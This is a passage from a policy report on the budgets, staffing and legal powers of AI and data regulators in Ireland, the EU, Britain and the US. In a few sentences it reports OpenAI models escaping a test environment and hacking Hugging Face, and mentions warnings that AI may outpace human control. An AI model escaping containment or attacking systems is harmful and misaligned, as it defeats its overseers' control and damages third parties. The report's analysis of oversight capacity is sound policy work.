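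It obtained them by agreement, however, because Irish law did not then let it fine a company for most breaches. Schrems complained that he never received formal decisions on his complaints. In 2013 the office also refused to investigate his claim that Facebook exposed data to American intelligence agencies by transferring it to the United States, saying that a European Commission decision had approved such transfers. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down that decision and ruled that national regulators must be free to examine such complaints. This dispute was about the office's reading of the law, so a bigger budget would not have settled it.

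### More money, and much later, large fines

The office's budget nearly doubled from about €1.9 million in 2014 to €3.65 million in 2015. By 2020 it was €16.9 million, and the staff had grown to about 145. Ireland's economy had recovered, Schrems's case had embarrassed the office, and the EU was preparing a stricter privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These changes overlapped, so the budget figures cannot show which mattered most.

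The new law took effect in May 2018 and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland's first fine on a large technology company under it, €450,000 for Twitter, came in December 2020. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 and Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion in 2023. The largest fines came six to eight years after the budget began to rise. Investigators needed time to learn the work, and companies contested each step.

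Money does not fully explain the fines either. Extra staff made Ireland's long investigations possible, but regulators in other countries made the penalties much heavier. Under the GDPR, those regulators can object to a draft Irish decision and take the dispute to a joint European board. Ireland had proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and the board required a higher fine. In the 2023 Meta case, Ireland had proposed no fine, and the board required one.

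### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The AI Act avoids part of the Irish problem by giving the European Commission's AI Office sole authority over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also limit large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*.

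According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), national market surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems, meaning the products built with models. They can request documents, evaluate systems already on sale and impose fines. Each member state must also have a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some high-risk products.

The digital omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved more of this work to Brussels. The table simplifies the division of work described in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

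| What needs checking | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems built on such a model by the same company or group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems used by police, border agencies, courts and banks | National authorities |
| Most other systems, such as a small firm's hiring software | National authorities |
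| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The omnibus also gives the AI Office four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to intervene against a system that only the AI Office may supervise, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Requests from 27 countries could become a heavy load, but the deadline stops the AI Office from quietly ignoring them.

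An Irish fiscal crisis would therefore weaken supervision of the largest AI developers less than the earlier one weakened supervision of Facebook. Supervision of those developers now depends mainly on the staffing and budget of a single office in Brussels.

### The AI Office's staff and money

Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission created the AI Office without additional funding in the EU's 2021–27 budget. Early plans were for about 100 staff. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would open that June with more than 140 staff. A year later the office had 100 posts, and Euronews (2025) reported that it hoped to reach 140 by December.

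It had passed that number by 2026. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Stan counted only 36 at the end of July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported about 40 in October.

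The headcount of 140 is therefore a poor measure of how many people can test an advanced model. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, including promoting research and innovation. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the AI Office's compliance unit also works on investigations, so the actual gap is smaller.

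At the end of July 2026 the EU said it was adding 38 people to the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). In the financial statement published with the omnibus proposal in November 2025, the European Commission had estimated that the new tasks would need 53 people, of whom 15 could move from other work and 38 would be new. If these are the same 38 posts, the new staff will mostly handle the systems that the omnibus transferred from national authorities and may add little to the testing of advanced models.

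The statement also budgeted for the 38 as contract staff or national experts on loan, while the final law's preamble calls for enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical knowledge. Contract staff can be hired more quickly than permanent staff, but they are easier to lose when money is short, since managers can save by letting contracts expire.

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. None of this was to come from industry fees. Most of the 2027 money, €6.3 million, was to come from the artificial intelligence line of the Digital Europe Programme, which also subsidises the development and use of AI. The sums are small enough for the programme to absorb, but a future commissioner could cut supervision to protect the subsidies.

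A shortage of money has held enforcement back, and so has a gap in the law. Uuk's newsletter summarises reporting by The New York Times that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, and quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who said it was "not on the level" he wanted. The newsletter also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, but the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and hiring more investigators would not change that.

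### Late appointments and a delayed law

Member states had to appoint their national authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those appointments were awaiting final approval. By 17 June nine states had appointed both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had appointed none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that tracks the Act.

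These counts measure appointments, which cost a government very little. Funding is harder to judge, especially where a state spreads AI oversight across many existing bodies, because that work may have no separate budget line.

Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland appointed about 15 authorities in September 2025 and called itself one of the few states fully ready to enforce the Act. Dividing the work among them uses each body's knowledge of its own industry, but it also leaves up to 15 employers looking for the same scarce specialists. But five months later, in comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland asked other governments to consider a German suggestion to give states longer to set up their supervisors, or to temporarily suspend legal action against those that were late.

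The slow start has already changed the law. High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to face detailed requirements from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed these to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also covers. The omnibus made the change because technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the rules were late, according to its preamble.

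The delay means that job applicants in Europe will wait 16 months longer for the safeguards. Thin national budgets don't explain all of it, since industry had also lobbied for lighter rules and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive. But the episode shows that weak oversight capacity can reduce protection even before enforcement begins, because governments that are slow to build their authorities create a reason to postpone the duties those authorities would enforce.

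### What counts as adequate

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to give its national authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on these resources and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027. The Commission passes the information to a board of national representatives, which can make recommendations.

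This is stronger than the law that applied to Ireland's data protection office in 2011, which mentioned necessary resources only in its preamble. But Article 70 sets no minimum budget, staffing level or number of checks. A finance ministry could cut an authority from 30 people to 15 and still call its resources adequate, and the same government would be the first to assess that claim.

The Commission can bring an infringement case against a state that breaks EU law, but the process takes years. It sends a formal notice, then a detailed opinion, and can then go to the Court of Justice. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission normally has to return to the court to obtain a financial penalty. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required states to appoint authorities by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took five states to court for failing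 to appoint an authority or to give it the necessary powers.

A failure to appoint anyone is easy to prove, but a case over inadequate funding would require judges to decide how many specialists a country needs. The state would probably argue that it was cutting spending everywhere. A fine would also take money from a government already short of it, so the Commission might hesitate to ask for one.

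Other countries can make up for some of the lost oversight. An authority that finds a dangerous system on its own market can restrict it there and must inform the Commission and the other states. A system sold across Europe could therefore come under scrutiny in the Netherlands even if nobody was checking it in a country in crisis. This helps little with systems used only locally, such as software a benefits office buys from a small domestic supplier. National authorities can also consult the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but according to the preamble of the omnibus, states may have to pay these experts at the Commission's rates, and the authorities with the fewest specialists may be the least able to afford them.

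### Deficit rules and the next EU budget

EU rules require governments to keep deficits within 3 per cent of GDP and debt within 60 per cent, or to bring them down towards those levels. Since a reform in 2024, governments above the limits must follow a path that restricts growth in their net spending for four to seven years. The EU opened deficit procedures against seven states in July 2024, including France, Italy and Poland. Governments can exceed their spending paths until 2028 to spend more on defence, but not to fund regulators.

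The spending rules do not require any government to cut an AI authority, and doing so would hardly reduce a national deficit. A body with 50 staff costing €100,000 each would need €5 million a year, while France's deficit is well over €100 billion. The danger comes from general measures, such as Ireland's 2009 hiring freeze, that treat every public employer alike. These do the most harm to bodies that are still recruiting, as most AI authorities will be for several years. Because the limits apply to spending minus new revenue measures, an authority that charged its costs to industry would use up little of the allowed growth.

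The AI Office is better protected from a sudden recession. The EU budget cannot run a deficit, but member states' contributions make up the difference when customs duties and other income fall short. A recession therefore does not automatically cut the Commission's spending the way it cuts an American state's.

The AI Office's funding is exposed when each seven-year EU budget ends. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028–34 that would merge the Digital Europe Programme into a large competitiveness fund. All 27 governments must approve the seven-year totals, and the European Parliament must consent. Governments that pay in more than they receive generally press for a smaller total, and a recession during the talks would strengthen their case. The AI Office's supervisors would then compete for money with factories, defence technology and research inside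 the new fund.

Under the preamble of the omnibus, the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to" the next seven-year budget. The commitment depends on negotiations in which the AI Office is a tiny item. If governments do not agree in time, the EU treaty extends the 2027 spending ceilings. That would prevent a sudden loss of money overall, but the law behind the Digital Europe Programme runs only to 2027, so the office's new posts would still need a legal source of funding.

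### Platforms pay a fee, but AI developers do not

The Commission already has a different way to pay for supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee for their own oversight. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them roughly in proportion to each service's number of users. No company has to pay more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. The basic formula is:

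Fee = the smaller of (total cost × the company's share of users) and (0.05% × last year's net income)

Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The cap allows a fee that large only if a company's worldwide profit is at least €22 billion.

The fee can raise less money in a recession because the cap falls with profits. Suppose supervision costs €40 million and two companies have equal numbers of users, so each owes €20 million. If one made a loss, its cap is zero and the other must pay more. A profit of €50 billion would limit the second company's fee to €25 million, leaving €15 million unpaid. If its profit then fell to €20 billion, it would pay only €10 million and the unpaid amount would double to €30 million, although the supervisor's work had not changed.

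Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on both companies, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) announced. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* explains that the decisions were annulled because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

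The ruling cost the Commission little money at first. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay and kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the method. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, observed that the judges did not decide whether the Commission's use of outside data to estimate user numbers was fair. The companies could therefore challenge a corrected fee on that ground. Firms with good lawyers can dispute the formula behind any levy, so a supervisor funded by one needs enough reserves to keep working during the case.

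The AI Act has no equivalent fee. The AI Office can fine developers but cannot charge them for routine supervision. According to Uuk, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI may have to pay a fee under the Digital Services Act, based on its European users. The cap would reduce that fee to zero in any year after OpenAI reported a loss. Any fee OpenAI did pay would fund supervision under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office would still depend on the EU budget to check the model behind ChatGPT.

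## Britain's AI Security Institute in a tight budget

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gained an additional £120 million in October 2026, when higher interest on the national debt was using up much of the government's room to spend. Its security work and small size helped it compete with far larger claims on the budget. Its position is still fragile, because no Act of Parliament protects it and companies can refuse to let it test their models.

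### A flat budget until 2030

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told Sunak that the pace of AI progress surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The article put the government's total backing for the institute at £360 million by May 2026.

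The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff on its website. The £66 million was its budget for 2025–26. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned to give it less after that, and AISI was one of the few programmes due to shrink in the department's published spending plans (DSIT, 2025).

| Programme | 2025–26 (£ million) | 2029–30 (£ million) | Change |
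|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | −9% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 145 | +12% |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main research funder | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
| ARIA, which funds high-risk research | 184 | 400 | +117% |

AISI's budget was to fall from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year for the four years from 2026–27. With inflation at 2 per cent, the 2029–30 budget would buy 16 per cent less than the 2025–26 budget did. The department described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". It also called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes.

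Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the four-year total of £240 million came from the Spending Review of June 2025. Ministers were then willing to let AISI shrink slightly while the department's research budget grew faster than inflation.

### How long the £120 million lasts

HM Treasury announced the increase in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. It did not say what period AISI's £120 million covers, and the effect of the money depends heavily on how long that is. The Treasury did promise £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that another item in the package, £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, covers three years.

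| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year (£ million) | Yearly budget, with the planned £60 million (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 120 | 180 |
| Two years | 60 | 120 |
| Three years | 40 | 100 |
| Four years | 30 | 90 |

Even spread over four years, the money would raise AISI's budget to about a third above its 2025–26 level. Spread over two years, it would raise the budget much more, but unless ministers then renewed the grant, the budget would fall by half and AISI might not be able to afford to keep the specialists it had recruited.

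The package also funds new bodies that will compete for those specialists. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that it includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £130 million will go to a national cyber shield and a centre that looks for software vulnerabilities.

### The Budget around it

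War in the Middle East had pushed up government borrowing costs since the spring. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that Britain would pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest as a result. Ministers ruled out broad tax rises and used part of their headroom, the margin by which they expect to meet their own borrowing rules. Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reported that headroom for 2029–30 had fallen by more than £8 billion to £15 billion. The economy was still officially forecast to grow by 1.2 per cent in 2026, so AISI's increase does not show how it would do in a recession.

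Departments were already under pressure to save. For the 2025 Spending Review, the UK government held its first zero-based review in nearly 18 years, which required departments to justify all their spending, not only increases. In *Public service spending*, an analysis for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Snape (2026) found that growth in departmental spending was slowing. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued in *John Healey’s underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) that the Chancellor had put off big decisions until 2027 and could not keep up short-term giveaways indefinitely. AISI's basic £60 million a year will be more exposed to cuts when ministers take those decisions than it was in October.

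### Why AISI grew, and what would outlast a recession

The institute's security purpose is probably its most durable advantage. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, and the institute works with the intelligence agencies on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, threats that a recession would not remove. The 2025 Spending Review put security among the country's main priorities and gave the intelligence agencies another £600 million after inflation. But the coalition government of 2010 cut defence while protecting health and overseas aid, so a security purpose may make a cut smaller without preventing it.

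The Prime Minister's interest is much less dependable. AI was not a priority for Andy Burnham shortly before he took office in the summer of 2026, according to the journalist Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. By 30 November he had announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda during Britain's 2027 presidency (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His interest grew within months and could fade as quickly if banks were failing and unemployment was rising. However, AISI has kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties.

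Incidents also helped. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company. In the week before the Treasury's announcement, flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, forced government websites across Europe offline. The same month, Stan reported, the AI minister said that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown security flaws in some public bodies' systems.

In late November, the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack that Burnham said AI had probably assisted. The attack came too late to explain the October funding, but it may help to protect it. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript of Burnham's session with senior MPs, records him saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the attention such events attract fades. After the scandals of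 2001 and the crash of 2008, American financial regulators' budget increases lasted only three or four years.

A minister looking for large savings in a recession would gain little by closing AISI, whose £120 million is less than 1 per cent of one year's extra debt interest. As with Europe's AI authorities, the main danger is a general cut that treats every unit alike. The institute would probably survive a recession, but with a tighter budget and a narrower programme.

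### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, has already had to change its work to suit the government. In March 2024 the UK government promised it a new £50 million over five years for health, the environment and sustainability, and defence (*Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*). The following year, employees alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it did more defence research. In August 2025 its leaders agreed to "step up" that work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025).

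The five-year promise was less than 18 months old, but it did not protect the Turing Institute from a minister who wanted different research, even though the institute is legally a charity and not part of a government department. Defence may not have been the only issue, because whistleblowers had also complained to the charity regulator that the institute's leaders misused public money and failed to deliver on its mission.

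AISI already does the work that ministers wanted from the Turing Institute, which helps to explain why AISI gained money while the Turing Institute came under threat. But AISI also studies how chatbots can change people's political opinions and how society can adapt to AI. If AISI came under similar pressure, its managers would find this research much harder to defend than tests for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

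### Regulators with their own income

Some British regulators with AI duties depend less on the Treasury. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, gets most of its income from an annual fee on organisations that handle personal data. The fee is set in broad bands by an organisation's size, not its profits, so a recession would reduce this income mainly by closing businesses. Ministers set the rates and raised them by about 30 per cent in February 2025.

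The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also charges fees to the firms it oversees. It monitors how they use AI, which its head and a deputy governor of the Bank discussed in a letter to ministers in April 2026 (Breeden and Woods (2026), in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*).

Both regulators have the legal power to demand information, which AISI does not. But neither is responsible for finding out whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power station, so their steadier income would do little to make up for lost testing at AISI.

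### The rising cost of a good test

In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that readers should consider how much computing the testers had paid for when interpreting a result, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

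One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. An AI agent attempting it has to plan, run commands, read the results and try again when something fails, and each action uses computing time. If the testers stop the agent when their budget runs out, they learn only that it could not finish for that price, and a criminal group or hostile state might be willing to pay more.

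Repeated attempts raise the cost further. Suppose that a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 10 attempts, testers have a 40 per cent chance of discovering that the model can do it, rising to 95 per cent with 60 attempts. A team that could afford only 10 would more often than not report that the model had failed every time, and policymakers could easily take this as evidence of safety.

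A flat budget can therefore buy weaker evidence each year. If AISI had money for ten thorough tests and the cost of each rose by 50 per cent a year, it could afford only about three after three years. It could also keep running ten tests but make each less thorough, which would look better in an annual report because the number of tests would not fall. Falling computing prices would offset part of the rise, but newer models can also make good use of much longer runs, which need more computing. AISI benefits from persuading ministers that testing is expensive, but they don't have to trust it to accept its argument, because a longer search finds at least as much as a shorter one.

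The institute's budget makes this problem more serious. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000. If 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of £60 million. Pensions and other staff add to the bill, but the institute probably still spends a much larger share on computing, grants and contracts than an ordinary inspectorate does. Managers could absorb a moderate cut without dismissing anyone, most easily by running cheaper tests.

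AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. These are useful for its own research and for models that anyone can download, but much less useful for the leading American models, which generally run on computers that the developers control.

### Help that companies can withdraw

AISI tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received another Anthropic model, Fable, before its release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

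By September this access looked less secure. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI had lost none of its funding, so money alone could not have prevented this. The American government can also restrict access, and Manthorpe wrote that its decision to cut off access to Fable had alarmed AI experts in other countries. Even when AISI receives a model, the developer does not tell it how the model was trained.

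The new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on developers in a different way. The government is giving it £100 million to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab cannot use the credits to pay scientists or buy a competitor's service, and "up to" does not guarantee a minimum. If the companies ran short of money and withdrew the credits, the lab would have to pay for the models itself or do less.

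The laboratory will look for dangerous organisms and will not regulate AI companies, so the gift creates less of a conflict of interest than credits for AISI would. Ministers would still be relying on the generosity of two companies whose models AISI tests.

### No basis in law

No Act of Parliament created AISI or sets out its duties. It is a directorate, so ministers can shrink it, merge it with another unit or close it without a vote on the institute itself. Any hiring freeze across the civil service would also apply to it. A freeze would be especially unfortunate after a crash in AI shares, because engineers who had expected to earn millions at an AI developer might then accept a salary of £145,000 at the institute.

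Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had not delivered them by August 2026, according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Westminster Brief records that when an MP asked in May whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, a minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Neither the rules nor the powers give AISI a right to see a model before release.

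Parliament also has trouble overseeing the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. MPs who know what AISI does are more likely to object if a minister cuts its budget.

Meanwhile, AISI's workload is growing. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The passages Burnham read to MPs the next day did not discuss AISI's budget, but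 they imply a need for more testing and more research into controlling AI.

Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to AI companies and other governments. He announced no new money for AISI at the same time, so the October grant will have to cover these tasks as well as more expensive tests.

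## The US government's AI testing centre, 2025–2026

CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's funding, but Congress had not approved the increase by early December. By then the centre had also lost two directors and almost stopped publishing its findings, for reasons that had little to do with money.

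### About $10 million a year

In a spending agreement for fiscal year 2026, Congress told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The agreement thus set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, but NIST could have given the centre less than $10 million without breaching it.

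Other published totals are higher because they count different things. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. This higher total probably explains why Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, rather than eight.

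NIST itself was not short of money that year. MeriTalk reported that the administration had asked for a cut of $325 million, but Congress raised the agency's total from $1,157 million to $1,847 million. Nearly all the increase went to one-off projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by 1.6 per cent, according to figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

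### What the 53.8 per cent cut would remove

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $993 million, or 53.8 per cent, for 2027, as a table in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) shows. Most of the cut would not affect the laboratories.

| Part of NIST's budget | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off projects chosen by Congress | 663.2 | 0 | −100% |
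| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | −100% |
| Laboratories | 843.9 | 729.2 | −14% |
| Building maintenance and repairs | 128.0 | 87.8 | −31% |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | −54% |

Two-thirds of the cut comes from ending the one-off projects, which Congress had funded for a single year. Another 18 per cent comes from abolishing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. Excluding those two items, NIST's budget would fall by about 15 per cent.

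That is still a substantial cut, and it would fall unevenly across the laboratories. AI was the only research area due for an increase. Compared with the cost of continuing existing programmes, biotechnology would lose 35 per cent, quantum science 32 per cent and basic measurement research 21 per cent. NIST planned to cut grants, contracts and equipment in these areas rather than posts, so scientists would keep their jobs but have much less to work with. The AI centre, which plans to test models for biological and chemical dangers, would have a weaker biology programme to turn to for help.

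Congress seemed likely to reject parts of the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill kept the manufacturing programme and added $275 million of new one-off projects, but it gave the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration had asked for. Members of Congress can defend a project in their own district more easily than a measurement laboratory, which has few local voters behind it.

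### What the extra $16 million would buy

The administration wanted to add $16 million to the centre's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28 million, apparently because they count an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of the centre's increase.

About $11 million of the new money was for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyberattacks. Most of these specialists would earn between $143,913 and $169,279. Pay and benefits would come to only about a third of the increase in the first year, because recruits would arrive gradually and the centre also needs research contracts, outside services and equipment.

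In its budget submission, NIST measured the benefit of the increase by the number of reports the centre would publish on advanced models. The centre would publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. Because these targets are numbers of reports, the centre could meet them with cheap tests.

A larger centre had support from industry as well as campaigners. ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, asked Congress for more money for the centre in a letter that the software company Workday and a software trade association also signed (ARI, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, separately urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

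### Waiting for a spending law

The new fiscal year began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. A continuing resolution keeps agencies at existing funding levels until 11 December (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). At $10 million a year, the centre would have about $2 million for those 72 days, compared with $5.3 million at the rate the administration requested.

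The 34 posts were delayed. The increase could have started early if Congress had written an exception for the centre into the stopgap, or if NIST had moved money from its other AI research. Moving money would have been limited by the $10 million ceiling and would have taken staff or equipment from other AI projects.

They may have to wait much longer. By the end of November, senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. The White House had also sent Congress a list of items to fund in the next stopgap. Trapnell mentions defence, the Golden Dome missile shield, wildfires and unnamed "other priorities", which may or may not include the centre.

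If a full-year law passed at the end of March, the centre could still receive all $27 million, but half the fiscal year would be over. NIST had planned for the new posts to be empty for a quarter of the first year, and they would instead be empty for at least half of it. Late money is also hard to spend well, since recruiting good specialists and negotiating contracts both take months. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the centre would not get the increase, even though nobody had voted against it.

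### Staff cuts and the shutdown of 2025

NIST's laboratories had 2,675 posts in fiscal year 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8 per cent, while the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. The number of AI posts rose from 81 to 93, so NIST evidently protected AI when it removed posts elsewhere. However, the AI figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not only the testing centre, and the totals don't show whether the people who left were those NIST most needed.

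In 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, leaving a quarter unused. It left no more than 3 per cent unused in quantum science and biotechnology. Vacancies do not obviously explain the difference, because by NIST's figures all three areas had about 83 per cent of their posts filled. The government was reorganising the AI centre that year and giving it a new name and mission, which may have delayed contracts, but NIST gives no reason in its budget submission.

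NIST planned to draw on the unused money to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, $14 million more than Congress had provided for that year. The work that money would have paid for in 2025 still came late, and a year's delay in AI testing can mean that the models to be tested are already obsolete.

The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 cannot have caused the underspending, because the fiscal year had ended the day before. It lasted 43 days, about 12 per cent of the new fiscal year. A testing team sent home for the whole period would have lost roughly 29 working days, while private developers kept working. NIST's annual figures do not show how many AI staff kept working or which tests were delayed, so the damage to the centre is uncertain.

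The budget dispute behind the shutdown also delayed the centre's funding for fiscal year 2026. Congress did not pass NIST's appropriation until January, more than three months into the fiscal year, and the executive branch then had to review the agency's spending plan. Both delays held the centre back in early 2026, and a larger appropriation would not have prevented them.

### Two directors gone in three months

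In April 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration disliked.

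The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. The two versions differ on whether he had really started, but neither involves a shortage of money.

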